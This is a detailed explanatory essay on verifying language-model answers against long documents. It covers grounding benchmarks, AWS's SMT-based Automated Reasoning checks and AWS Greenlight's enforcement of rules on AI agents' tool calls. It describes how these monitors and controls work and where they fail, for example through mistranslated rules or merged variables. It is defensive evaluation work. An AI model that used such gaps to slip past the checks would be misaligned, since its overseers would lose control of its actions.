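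Some judges assess the whole answer at once instead of splitting it. Google's *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) popularised this approach in a benchmark with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. It ranks models by how often their answers are supported by the document, and it disqualifies answers that don't properly address the question. Without that rule, a model could score well by being vague. Operators have the same problem, because an answer like "the contract contains provisions on termination" can pass a grounding check without answering the user's question.

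*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the documents but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, and tested both on 320 responses that people had already rated. The published rates imply that 68 were ungrounded, and that GPT-5 passed 22 of these and Gemini passed 35. GPT-5 also rejected 69 of the 252 grounded responses, and Gemini rejected 42. Overall, GPT-5 was right 72% of the time and Gemini 76%, whereas a judge that approved everything would have been right 79% of the time. Averaging verdicts from judges like these over thousands of answers can still rank models usefully, but a single verdict from either is weak evidence. The documents also avoid some of the difficulties of the exit fee, since the task writers were told to leave out mathematical and logical reasoning.

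### Tests at 80,000 tokens

Most tests of grounding use sources much shorter than the contract. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Faithful*, note that contracts often run to 15,000 to 30,000 tokens and regulatory filings to over 100,000, while many small checkers accept only about 8,000. They extended one checker's limit to 32,000 tokens and tested it on 337 answers about documents that averaged 17,500 tokens. It found 55% of the unsupported content. A checker limited to 8,000 tokens had to truncate 95% of the samples and found 6%.

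The comparison shows how much damage cutting the input can do, but lost evidence doesn't fully explain it. A checker that can't find the evidence ought to flag more of an answer as unsupported, not less. The answer comes last in the input, so the cut may also have removed part of it. Even with its longer window, the extended model used evidence reliably only up to about 2,000 tokens away in a separate test, and did poorly beyond 4,000.

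*LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can tell accurate summaries of novels from ones with errors, using Chinese and English sources of about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 and 100,000 tokens. Models made some of the errors while writing summaries and introduced others when instructed to alter accurate ones. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty summaries flagged and the share of accurate ones passed, so guessing scores 50%.

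| Model, reading the whole source | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.2-chat | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.8% | 60.8% | 53.3% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on *LongNovel* | 77.3% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
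| MiniCheck-7B | 50.0% | 39.2% | 42.0% | 31.0% |

The paper describes a general decline with length, but the best model didn't decline. Even so, at 100,000 tokens DeepSeek-v4-flash missed about one faulty summary in six and rejected about one sound summary in six. Each of the two longest sets has only 100 summaries, so the uncertainty ranges are wide, at 75% to 90% for DeepSeek-v4-flash at 100,000 tokens and 65% to 82% for GPT-5.2-chat. *LongNovel* did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

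MiniCheck's results show the risk of using a small checker in conditions it wasn't designed for. Its context window holds 32,000 tokens, and scores below 50% mostly reflect output without a valid verdict, which the benchmark counts as wrong. Training made a small model competitive with the large ones, though the model may partly have learned to recognise how the altered summaries were written. When trained only on errors that models had made naturally, Qwen3-8B scored 71% at 100,000 tokens and 58% at 16,000.

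Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, also used long sources, but tested the answers themselves. Some questions were about people or details that the documents didn't contain. Among 35 open-weight models, the best invented an answer 1.2% of the time at 32,000 tokens. The lowest rate nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 all 11 models that could take the input exceeded 10%. So models invent more answers at the lengths where grounding checks have been tested least.

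| Test | Source length in tokens | Task | Reaches 80,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | About 5,000 on average, for both versions together | Finding removed lines | No |
| Bernardelle and colleagues | 2,048 to 16,384 | Judging claims with evidence in filler | No |
| Mujahid and colleagues | Averages of 6,100 to 14,700 | Scoring reworded summaries | No |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,000 to 24,000 | Finding unsupported content in answers | No |
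| Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues | About 21,000 on average | Judging claims about papers | No |
| Cheng and colleagues | Up to 32,000 | Judging whole answers | No |
| *LongNovel* | 16,000 to 100,000 | Judging summaries of novels | Yes |
| Roig | 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 | Answering questions | Yes, but doesn't test checks |

### A strong model or a small checker

The first reason to use retrieval and a small checker is lower cost. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues used about 2,200 tokens per claim with retrieval and 21,000 with the whole paper. If retrieval also used 2,200 tokens per claim on the 80,000-token contract, checking against the whole contract would take about 36 times as many. A small model also has a lower price per token.

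A small checker can also be accurate when it has the right passage. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), MiniCheck averaged 86 across 11 existing test sets, compared with 84 for GPT-4o and 87 for o3-mini. Small checkers can be less accurate on unfamiliar subjects. *FISCAL* (2025) found that MiniCheck was right on 72% of the paper's own financial claims, and on 87% after training on similar ones. The same training added only 4 to 6 points on two outside sets of financial claims.

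Retrieval can improve a strong model's judgement by removing distractions. On claims taken from papers, o4-mini accepted 87% when it read the whole paper, 90% with the best retrieval and 99% when the team gave it the correct section. All these claims were true, so a lenient judge would also score well. A fairer comparison used 800 claims from real reviews, which the team had labelled against the papers. All five models tested did better with retrieval, and o4-mini's score rose from 44% to 51%. Some of this gain came from the mix of labels, because the most common correct label was "Not Determined", which is also what a judge tends to answer after a failed search. On a measure that gives all four labels equal weight, o4-mini gained only about 4 points.

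*LongNovel* found weaker support for retrieval at greater lengths. Its method divided each summary into 75-character blocks, matched them with parts of the novel and rejected the summary if any block failed. GPT-5.2-chat gained 2 points at 64,000 tokens and 1 at 100,000, both well within the margin of error. At the same lengths, DeepSeek-v3 fell from 68% and 67% to roughly chance, which the paper attributes to errors accumulating over many small decisions. A 1,500-word English summary would make about 120 blocks, roughly as many as the contract's segments. Larger blocks might have given a different result.

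The best argument for reading the whole document is that checking for exceptions and absences requires it, though none of these tests measures how well a strong model finds an exception in an 80,000-token contract. For the client's question, the firm could use the small checker for the notice period and give the other three claims to a strong model with the full contract. Words such as "any", "never", "only" and "nothing" are a rough sign that a claim needs the full contract. The strong model can check all three claims in one reading, so it processes the contract's 80,000 tokens only once.

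The firm should also require the strong model to quote the clauses it relies on. Because language models can invent quotations too, *Understanding before verifying* adds a step that matches each quotation to a sentence in the source. An ordinary text search can do this for the contract with very little computing. It will detect a made-up clause, but it can't show that the model overlooked Schedule 6.

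## Turning a long rulebook into rules a solver can check

A language model can read the whole 80,000-token contract and still miss the ban in Schedule 6 on leaving in the first year. Once that ban is one of a solver's rules, the solver always applies it together with the others, however far apart they were in the document. But a language model first has to turn Schedule 6 into the right rule and link it to clause 14.1, and it can get either step wrong.

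According to An and colleagues, AWS's Automated Reasoning checks consist of a builder that produces the policy model and a verifier that tests each answer against it.

### From the rulebook to a policy model

The builder first splits the document into stretches of text called spans. An and colleagues chose this because language models reason less well when their input is long and contains distracting material.

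A language model picks out the statements in each span that it can express in logic and translates them into variables, custom types and rules. Each variable also has a plain English description. The paper's running example is a park's ticket policy, in which low-season admission costs 75% of the regular fee. The builder writes this as `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`. The notation is SMT-LIB, a standard language for solvers that puts each operator before the things it applies to, and the arrow `=>` means "if... then".

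If a rule has faulty syntax, the builder sends the error back to the language model for repair. This step catches only syntax errors, so it would miss a well-formed rule in which the model wrote 0.57 instead of 0.75.

Within a span, the model keeps a list of the variables it has already created so it can reuse them. Different spans may still produce different variables for the same thing, so the builder merges these afterwards. It converts each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and replaces each group of similar variables with a single one. If two variables have the same name but don't fall into the same group, it renames them. Finally, it combines all the rules and deletes exact duplicates.

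### From an answer to a finding

The verifier translates a question and its answer into premises (the facts of the case) and conclusions (what the answer claims about them). In "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion is that the visitor can enter.

Three language models each produce a translation, and a solver compares the translations by logical meaning, so two can agree even if they look different. The confidence score is the share of translations that support a reading. If two models translate an answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third as "entry is allowed", the two readings score 2/3 and 1/3. By default, all three models must agree before the verifier continues. The whole check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average.

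Requiring agreement catches many mistranslations, but not those that all three models make. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* gives the example of a variable called `tenureMonths`, described only as how long the employee has worked. A model may translate "2 years" as 2 instead of 24. If all three models did this, and the handbook put employees on probation for their first six months, the solver would prove, with a confidence of 1.0, that someone with two years' service is still on probation. AWS recommends putting the unit and the conversion in the variable's description.

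The verifier returns one of seven findings for each claim, which the table lists in the order the verifier checks for them. The last column comes from an experiment in which An and colleagues had a language model use the verifier's feedback to revise answers that were not Valid. The answers concerned real policies from six businesses.

| Finding | Meaning | Became Valid within five revisions |
|---|---|---|
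| TooComplex | The text or its translation is over the size limit | Not reported |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The models don't agree enough on what the text means | 24.6% |
| NoTranslations | The models can't express the text in the policy's variables | 40.0% |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the rules | 0.0% |
| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts the rules and premises | 83.3% |
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the rules and premises | Already Valid |
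| Satisfiable | The conclusion is consistent with the rules and premises but doesn't follow from them | 68.8% |

Rewriting the answer usually works for Invalid and Satisfiable findings. It works much less well for TranslationAmbiguous and NoTranslations findings, and it never worked for Impossible ones. In these cases the fault is often in the policy model, which may lack a variable, have two variables for one concept, or contain conflicting rules.

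The verifier checks for Impossible before Valid because anything follows from a contradiction. If the premises contradicted the rules, the solver could prove both that a customer is owed a refund and that she isn't.

A single answer can have several findings. If one claim is Valid and another part of the answer returns NoTranslations, the verifier has proved the first claim but hasn't checked the other part. The application therefore needs to check every finding before it releases the answer.

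Satisfiable findings need particular care because the answer can still be wrong. AWS's example of a well-written rule is `(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`, which states who qualifies for parental leave but not who doesn't. Suppose a chatbot tells an employee with three months' service that she qualifies. People reading the handbook would assume that the rule excludes her, but logically it doesn't, so the solver returns Satisfiable. An application that holds back only Invalid answers would then show her the wrong answer. For the solver to return Invalid, the policy model also needs a rule that employees with shorter service don't qualify.

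### A park ticket with and without credits

An and colleagues use the park's ticket policy to show how rules can interact in ways that a language model misses. The policy has these terms:

- Regular admission is $50, and low-season admission is 75% of that.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors can pay up to half the resulting fee with credits, each worth $1. Credits cost $0.60 each and come in blocks of five.
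- Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit in the low season, and the chatbot replies that $35.40 is not enough.

| | Without credits | With 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season admission | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the senior discount | $22.50 (40% off) | $28.125 (25% off) |
| After the $10 processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
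| Cost of credits | $0 | $9 |
| Cash for the rest of the fee | $32.50 | $23.125 |
| Spending before tax | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| Spending with 10% tax | $35.75 | $35.3375 |

Without credits she is 35 cents short. With 15 credits she can get in with 6 cents to spare, so the chatbot is wrong. No other number of credits works. She would spend $39.74 with 5 credits or $37.54 with 10, and 20 credits would exceed half the fee.

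An and colleagues gave the same policy and answer to two language models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both judged the chatbot's answer valid. They calculated the price without credits correctly, but they never calculated the total with credits, which they dismissed because using them reduces the discount.

AWS's verifier returned Satisfiable, along with two scenarios, one in which the senior has 15 credits and gets in, and one in which she has none and doesn't. The chatbot's answer, "entry is not allowed", was wrong because she had asked whether there was any way to get in. The result was Satisfiable because the translation didn't specify how many credits she buys, which makes the answer true in some cases and false in others. Satisfiable doesn't count as approval, and the chatbot can use the scenarios to correct its answer.

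### How the policy model grows with the document

The park's policy fits in a paragraph. An and colleagues also put a 274-page document through the builder, which produced 1,968 variables (about seven per page), plus roughly two custom types and five rules per page.

At the same density, a document would reach AWS's cap of 50 types after about 23 pages, before it reached the cap on variables. AWS accepts at most 50,000 characters in one upload, or about 25 pages. A document of that length would produce around 55 types, 180 variables and 134 rules, so a single upload could reach the cap on types before the customer merged in a second part.

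Large policy models are also harder to get right. With more spans, the same concept appears more often in separate translations, so the builder has more merging to do. If it fails to merge `tenureMonths` with `monthsOfService`, the translating models may not all use the same one. AWS warns that this can produce TranslationAmbiguous findings even for clear questions. A reviewer can spot such pairs in a list of 30 variables, but 1,968 variables form about 1.9 million possible pairs.

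Merging variables that should stay separate is also a risk. If the builder treats the client's notice period and the supplier's notice period as one variable because their descriptions are similar, the policy model will contain a rule that isn't in the contract.

A long list of variables may bring back the problem that splitting the document was meant to solve. AWS's suggested improved description for `tenureMonths` is 40 words, or about 53 tokens. If the translating models receive a description of that length for every variable, 1,968 variables come to roughly 100,000 tokens for each question, compared with about 11,000 for 200 variables. AWS confirms that each additional variable slows validation.

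Cross-references are another weak point. An and colleagues list them, along with numerical tables and implicit assumptions, as hard to formalize without human review. The exit fee in the law firm's contract depends on three distant passages. Suppose the builder turns clause 14.5 into "the exit fee is three times `monthlyCharge`" and Schedule 3 into "`serviceFee` is £8,000", but fails to merge the two variables. The policy model then leaves the monthly charge undefined, so the solver returns Satisfiable for both the correct claim that the exit fee is £24,000 and a wrong claim that it is £30,000.

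That failure is fairly safe, since the verifier approves neither claim. Losing the link between clause 14.1 and Schedule 6 is worse. If clause 14.1 becomes "`mayLeave` is true" and Schedule 6 becomes a rule about a separate variable, `terminationPermitted`, the solver finds no conflict between them. The verifier then marks an answer that the client can leave in month five as Valid. The proof is correct for the rules the solver was given, but those rules don't connect the two variables.

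The builder's quality report helps somewhat by identifying groups of rules that share no variables with the others. AWS notes that these groups can be harmless, as when a handbook covers both leave and expenses. But if the only rule from Schedule 6 is in a group of its own, a reviewer should check whether it has lost its connection to clause 14.1.

### An airline's exceptions

An and colleagues found a related problem in Ryanair's refund policy. The document begins with a broad statement that passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated are not entitled to a refund. Much later, it lists special circumstances in which they may be, including when the airline denied them boarding. The builder translated these passages into two separate rules:

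- If the flight operated and the passenger didn't travel, the passenger is not eligible for a refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, the passenger is eligible for a refund.

The team then tested a correct answer, that a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated is eligible, and the finding was Impossible. A person would understand that the later passage is an exception to the earlier one, but in formal logic neither rule takes priority. Together they imply that no passenger can be denied boarding on a flight that operates.

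The remedy is to write the exception into the general rule, so that a passenger is not eligible if the flight operated, the passenger didn't travel, and none of the special circumstances applies. The same must be done for every exception in the list. The builder can easily fail to do this when the general rule and the exceptions are in different spans, and An and colleagues report that it repeatedly did.

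The two rules can both be true for any passenger to whom only one applies, so a check that looks only for rules that can never both be true would miss the conflict. The team found it by testing a question to which both rules applied.

An Impossible finding at least shows that something is wrong. If the builder had left out the denied-boarding exception altogether, the verifier would have marked the correct answer Invalid. Worse, if a chatbot had wrongly told the passenger she was not entitled to a refund, the verifier would have marked that answer Valid.

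Some problems came from the document itself. It offers a refund if the departure is delayed by at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who travel anyway can claim it. It's also unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. No translation method can settle such questions, so someone at the airline has to decide them. Reviewing this one policy took several person-hours but improved the verifier's results.

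### Building a policy in parts

In its guides, AWS advises customers not to upload a complex document all at once. It recommends building and testing a small part first, because it considers ten well-tested rules more useful than a hundred untested ones. For a long rulebook, the procedure is roughly as follows.

1. **Choose and split the text.** Remove tables of contents, disclaimers and anything else that contains no rules, then split the remainder by subject. AWS's example is an employee handbook split into leave, benefits and expenses. For the contract, the part on leaving should include clause 14, Schedule 6 and the definitions they use, even though these are far apart. A split by page number would separate them.
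2. **Rewrite unclear passages.** AWS suggests having a language model restate legal or narrative prose as numbered if-then rules. A person must compare the result with the original, because the model may invent rules or drop exceptions. It helps to ask the model to quote its source for each rule and list anything ambiguous.
3. **Define shared variables in advance.** A customer can give the builder a list of variables before it reads any text. Using the same list for every part should reduce the number of duplicates.
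4. **Build one part and clean it up.** The instructions to the builder should describe the application and give examples of users' questions. Afterwards, the reviewer deletes unused variables, merges duplicates and resolves conflicts. Unconditional rules such as "`mayLeave` is true" need special attention, because they rule out every case in which the statement is false. They are appropriate only for limits that always hold, such as an age never being negative.
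5. **Read the fidelity report.** This report compares the policy model with the source document, as described below.
6. **Test, repair and test again.** The reviewer writes questions and answers with the finding each should produce. If one fails, the fault may be in the rules or in the translation of the answer. The service can also generate scenarios directly from the rules, without any translation. If one of these contradicts what the rulebook's owner expects, the fault is in the rules.
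7. **Merge in the next part.** The customer then repeats steps 4 to 6 and reruns the tests for all the earlier parts, because a new rule can conflict with an old one. Anyone who does this through the programming interface must send the complete existing policy with the new text, or the new rules will replace it.

The fidelity report in step 5 gives a coverage score, which shows how much of the source document the policy model captures, and an accuracy score for each rule. It also breaks the source into numbered statements and shows how many rules and variables are based on each one. The builder left out any statement that has no rules or variables, and may have inferred or invented any rule that has no supporting statement.

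AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) announced the links between rules and source text in February as a way to make review easier. With them, a lawyer who can't read SMT-LIB can check whether the policy model reflects the contract. The service can also display each rule in structured English, which it produces from fixed templates so that no language model can introduce new errors.

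A policy model can have a high coverage score and still be missing an exception. Suppose the model includes every one of a contract's 200 statements except Schedule 6. If coverage is the share of statements captured, it will be 99.5%. The law firm should look up the most important statements individually. A rule with a good accuracy score may also fail to work properly with the others, as in the airline example, where both rules were reasonable translations of their own passages.

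After any edit, the reviewer has to regenerate the report, since the old one describes the previous version. When the rulebook itself changes, AWS lets the customer submit the revised document with a description of the changes instead of starting over.

### What the proof covers

For each Valid, Invalid or Impossible finding, the verifier supplies the rules that led to it, so someone else can confirm the reasoning with a separate theorem prover. Because the solver's step is exact, a Valid conclusion must be true if the rules and premises hold as stated.

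The translations on either side of that step carry no such guarantee. The builder can misread the rulebook, and the verifier can misread the answer. AWS's best-practice page accidentally includes a mismatch of this kind. It describes a policy as giving parental leave to full-time employees with "12+ months" of service, but the rule beneath it, `(> tenureMonths 12)`, requires more than 12. An employee with exactly 12 months qualifies under the description but not under the rule. If a chatbot correctly told her that she qualified, the solver would correctly find that this doesn't follow from the rule it was given.

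A proof also assumes that the user's facts are true. If a customer says that the airline denied her boarding, the verifier treats this as a premise and doesn't check the airline's records. The solver can't detect that the rulebook is out of date or contains a mistake.

Formal verification of software has the same limitation. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate the company's agent software into formal logic, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs but not evidence that the software is correct, because a proof covers only the formal model and the requirements someone wrote for it. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make.

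The same applies to rulebooks. A better language model might have identified the airline's later passage as an exception, but a better solver wouldn't have. An and colleagues expect their system to improve as language models do. But a person who knows the airline's policy will still have to confirm the result.

### AWS Greenlight and rules for agents

AWS Greenlight, a new service for AI agents, avoids one of the two translations. An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to other software. A call to issue a refund might contain the customer's number and an amount of £450. If the rule limits refunds to £200, Greenlight can compare the two amounts directly, without needing three language models to agree on what the agent meant.

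According to *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026), a language model drafts Greenlight's policies from materials the customer selects, such as procedures, security standards and logs of past tool calls. A solver looks for conflicts between the rules and for ways the agent could reach resources it shouldn't. Before approving a change, the customer can see which recorded calls it would have blocked. Greenlight then enforces the rules outside the agent's software, so the agent can't alter them, and denies access to any tool or network address the customer hasn't allowed.

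AWS says its existing service, AgentCore Policy, checks each of an agent's requests against written policies. Frank Dickson, an analyst at Dickson Research interviewed in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), says Greenlight also examines possible sequences of tool calls before the rules take effect, and its rules can depend on what has already happened in a task. He says it looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send email outside the company could leak those records, even if each permission is reasonable.

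AWS bases its case for proof over testing partly on how errors accumulate. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, said in a keynote that an error rate of 0.1% leaves only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). If errors are independent, the figure is 37%. A proof can cover every sequence of steps that an agent might take, which testing can't. Wheatley reports AWS's claim that companies will therefore need to test each rule only once.

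Garman also said that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That fairly describes how the solver applies a finished rule, but a language model still has to interpret the company's documents to draft the rule. If the refund procedure allows larger refunds with a manager's approval and the draft omits this, Greenlight will block those legitimate refunds every time. If the draft omits the limit, nothing will stop an agent with permission to issue refunds from issuing one for £4,500.

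Dickson makes much the same criticism. He thinks tool calls are well suited to logic but that turning a company's intentions into formal rules is the harder problem, because many policies exist only in old folders, in experienced employees' memories or as unwritten exceptions. He says mathematics can show that a rulebook is consistent but not that it is right. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director whom CBINEWS also quotes, adds that some instructions cannot be formalized at all. A company can set a maximum refund, but an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers needs a person to interpret it.

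Structured data doesn't remove every run-time error either, and Dickson notes that AWS's documentation acknowledges this. Greenlight relies on tools to report their actions accurately, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the mistake. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't apply to other spellings, and some questions produce no definite result.

Checking agents against long rulebooks is one of the intended uses. LoanLogics, a mortgage-audit company, wants to check that its agents follow thousands of policies from government agencies, investors and banks, Pogorelec reports. Someone will have to make sure the formal rules match all those policies. Garman acknowledged the work involved when he told AWS's partner companies that customers "need your help" to put the new tools into practice (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At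 AI Agent Governance*).

Dickson advises companies to run new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, and to make a named person responsible for each rule. He also recommends keeping a person in charge of any action that can't be undone until the rules have proved reliable.

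## What an advertised accuracy of 99% measures

AWS advertises "up to 99%" accuracy for its verifier. The main published evidence is a test by An and colleagues, who gave the verifier 563 answers to questions about UK government policies. Of these, 377 were correct and 186 were wrong. Language models can translate the same answer differently between runs, so the team checked each answer three times, making 1,689 decisions in total. The verifier approved an answer if it found it Valid and held it back otherwise.

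| | Approved | Held back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

These counts give four very different percentages.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals | 1 − 10/1,689 | 99.4% |
| Precision | Share of approved answers that are correct | 169/179 | 94.4% |
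| Recall | Share of correct answers that the verifier approves | 169/1,131 | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | (169 + 548)/1,689 | 42.4% |

Only soundness is above 99%. The verifier's accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42%, lower than the 67% it would have scored by approving every answer unread. Precision is the most useful of the four measures for someone looking at a Valid finding, because it is the chance that the approved answer is correct. In this test, about one approval in 18 was wrong.

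### Why holding back answers raises soundness

A verifier that never approves anything has a soundness of 100%, because it makes no wrong approvals. A program that crashes on every input also has a soundness of 100% if the testers count a crash as withholding the answer.

An and colleagues count errors this way, which affects their results for LINC, an academic system that also translates text into logic. LINC's soundness was 99.9%, higher than that of AWS's verifier. But it gave approval in only 76 of 1,689 decisions, and in 696 cases it couldn't translate the text at all. An and colleagues acknowledge that soundness "rewards abstention" and is incomplete without recall.

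Soundness also depends on how many of the answers are wrong. It equals one minus the product of the share of wrong answers and the rate at which the verifier approves them. In AWS's test, 33% of the answers were wrong, and the verifier approved 1.8% of those. In the next table, only the share of wrong answers changes, while the approval rate stays at 1.8% and recall at 14.9%.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Soundness | Precision | Wrong approvals per 10,000 answers |
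|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 99.4% | 9 |
| 10% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 18 |
| 33% (AWS's test) | 99.4% | 94.4% | 59 |
| 50% | 99.1% | 89.3% | 90 |
| 80% | 98.6% | 67.6% | 143 |

The same verifier would therefore look better with a good chatbot than with a poor one. If only 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, a verifier that approves every answer has a soundness of 99%. The 1.8% figure is better for comparing products because it doesn't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers, though it may change if the kind of wrong answer changes.

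### The argument for a cautious verifier

An and colleagues chose soundness because customers who run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day told them they want to know how likely any one request is to end in a wrong approval. The chatbot or a member of staff can still deal with a correct answer that the verifier holds back, so An and colleagues describe low recall as "more deferrals, not more failures".

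The strength of this argument depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The team also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a judge, which read the policy and reasoned at length before giving a verdict. Over the 1,689 decisions, it approved correct answers 453 more times than AWS's verifier did, and wrong answers 39 more times. AWS's verifier is therefore the better choice if one wrong approval does more harm than holding back about 12 correct answers. If only 10% of the answers were wrong, the break-even point would be about 52 correct answers. A bank might easily accept that trade-off for loan offers, but a shop probably wouldn't for questions about delivery times.

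In some applications, a false alarm is worse than a missed error. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes a verifier for automated computer tasks where this is true, provided that other safeguards are in place. The operator sets a limit on wrongly blocked steps, runs the verifier first in a mode that only logs its scores, and then picks the threshold that catches the most errors within that limit.

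Deferrals also cost money. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), a post for start-ups, compares two ways for a company to check 100,000 short answers a month. Staff could review them all for $80,000, or $0.80 each, while AWS's checks would cost $13.60. But suppose that 10% of the answers are wrong and the verifier performs as it did in the test. It would approve about 13,600 answers and hold back 86,400, which would cost about $69,000 for staff to review. Nearly all of the saving depends on recall, which the post does not report.

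Automatic revision can reduce this cost. In An and colleagues' experiment with six businesses' policies, which people had already helped to refine, three rounds of revision raised the share of Valid answers from 9% to 46%, which would bring the monthly review bill down to about $43,000. Revision helped less on the UK government policies, where the share rose from 10.5% to 23.6% after up to ten rounds.

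The verifier itself decided which revised answers were Valid, so these gains don't show that the answers were correct. The team compared the revised answers with human labels for only 14 questions, none of which the policies answered. After the revisions, the verifier had approved an answer to one of the 14, while the four other methods had approved between 9 and 14.

Each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. If an answer stays wrong through three revisions and each of the four checks has an independent 1.8% chance of approving it, the chance that at least one does is about 7%. The 99.4% comes from checking answers without revising them, so a company that uses revision needs to measure wrong approvals at the end of the process.

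### Other checks on the same answers

An and colleagues used the same answers to test several other checks, including MiniCheck and the judging prompts from FACTS Grounding, which they ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows a selection.

| Check | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
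| AWS, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| AWS, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| Model as judge, three verdicts agree | 366 | 30 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% |
| Model as judge, long reasoning | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |
| FACTS Grounding, answer judged in parts | 798 | 85 | 95.0% | 90.4% | 70.6% |
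| MiniCheck | 954 | 195 | 88.5% | 83.0% | 84.4% |
| FACTS Grounding, answer judged whole | 991 | 274 | 83.8% | 78.3% | 87.6% |

AWS's verifier approved far fewer wrong answers than most of the others, but it also approved far fewer answers overall. To help separate the effect of approving fewer answers from the ability to distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, suppose someone cancelled the approvals of the judge with long reasoning at random until 179 were left, as many as AWS's verifier gave. On average, 166 would be correct and 13 wrong. Soundness would be 99.2%, above AWS's 99% target, and recall would be 14.7%.

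Most of the gap in soundness between the two comes from one approving less often than the other. The remaining difference, 10 wrong approvals against 13, is too small for this test to confirm. MiniCheck would still have about 30 wrong approvals after the same adjustment, so AWS's verifier seems to judge these answers better than MiniCheck.

Cancelling approvals at random would be useless in practice. The rules and scenarios that AWS's verifier returns with many of its findings may be a better reason to buy it than its advertised 99% accuracy.

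The results also depend on the agreement setting, which customers can change. Requiring all three translations to agree cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut correct approvals from 317 to 169. With a single translation, the verifier missed the 99% target.

### An airline's policy before and after review

The main test used policy models that nobody had corrected. To see what human review adds, An and colleagues tested two versions of the policy model for Ryanair's refund rules, one straight from the builder and one that people had spent several hours correcting. The test had 62 answers, 44 correct and 18 wrong.

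| | Before review | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Wrong answers approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Precision | 84.6% | 100% |
| Recall | 25.0% | 45.5% |

(The paper gives the rate of wrong approvals before review as 8.7%, but its own counts make it 2 in 18, or 11.1%.)

Before review, the verifier missed AWS's 99% target on a real company's policy. Review reduced both kinds of error, but the verifier still held back more than half of the correct answers.

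The 100% is based on only 18 wrong answers, too few to rule out a substantial error rate. A verifier that wrongly approved 15% of wrong answers would still approve none of the 18 about one time in 20, so the result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 15%. The reviewers had also run some of the tests while making their corrections, and only about a third were new to them. If that third included six of the wrong answers, the new tests alone would be compatible with a rate of up to 39%.

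### Short documents and altered answers

The UK government policies in the main test are much shorter than an 80,000-token rulebook. AWS used 59 documents from *ConditionalQA* (Sun, Cohen and Salakhutdinov, 2021), a collection of 652 documents built from web pages on subjects such as visas and driving penalties. Documents in the full collection average 1,358 tokens, or less than three ordinary pages, and the longest has 9,230. An 80,000-token rulebook is 59 times as long as the average and nearly nine times as long as the longest.

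Even the longest test document, at about 37,000 characters, would fit within AWS's limit of 50,000 characters for one upload, so the test didn't require anyone to build a policy in parts and merge them. An and colleagues also put a 274-page document through the builder and counted its rules and variables, but they didn't measure how accurately the verifier used them. If the average test document produced variables at the same density, it would have about 20, compared with roughly 1,150 for an 80,000-token rulebook.

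In the November 2025 version of their paper, An and colleagues wrote that the builder's policy models worked well without review partly because the test policies were "small and self-contained". They added that real policies can be much larger and typically need people to refine them.

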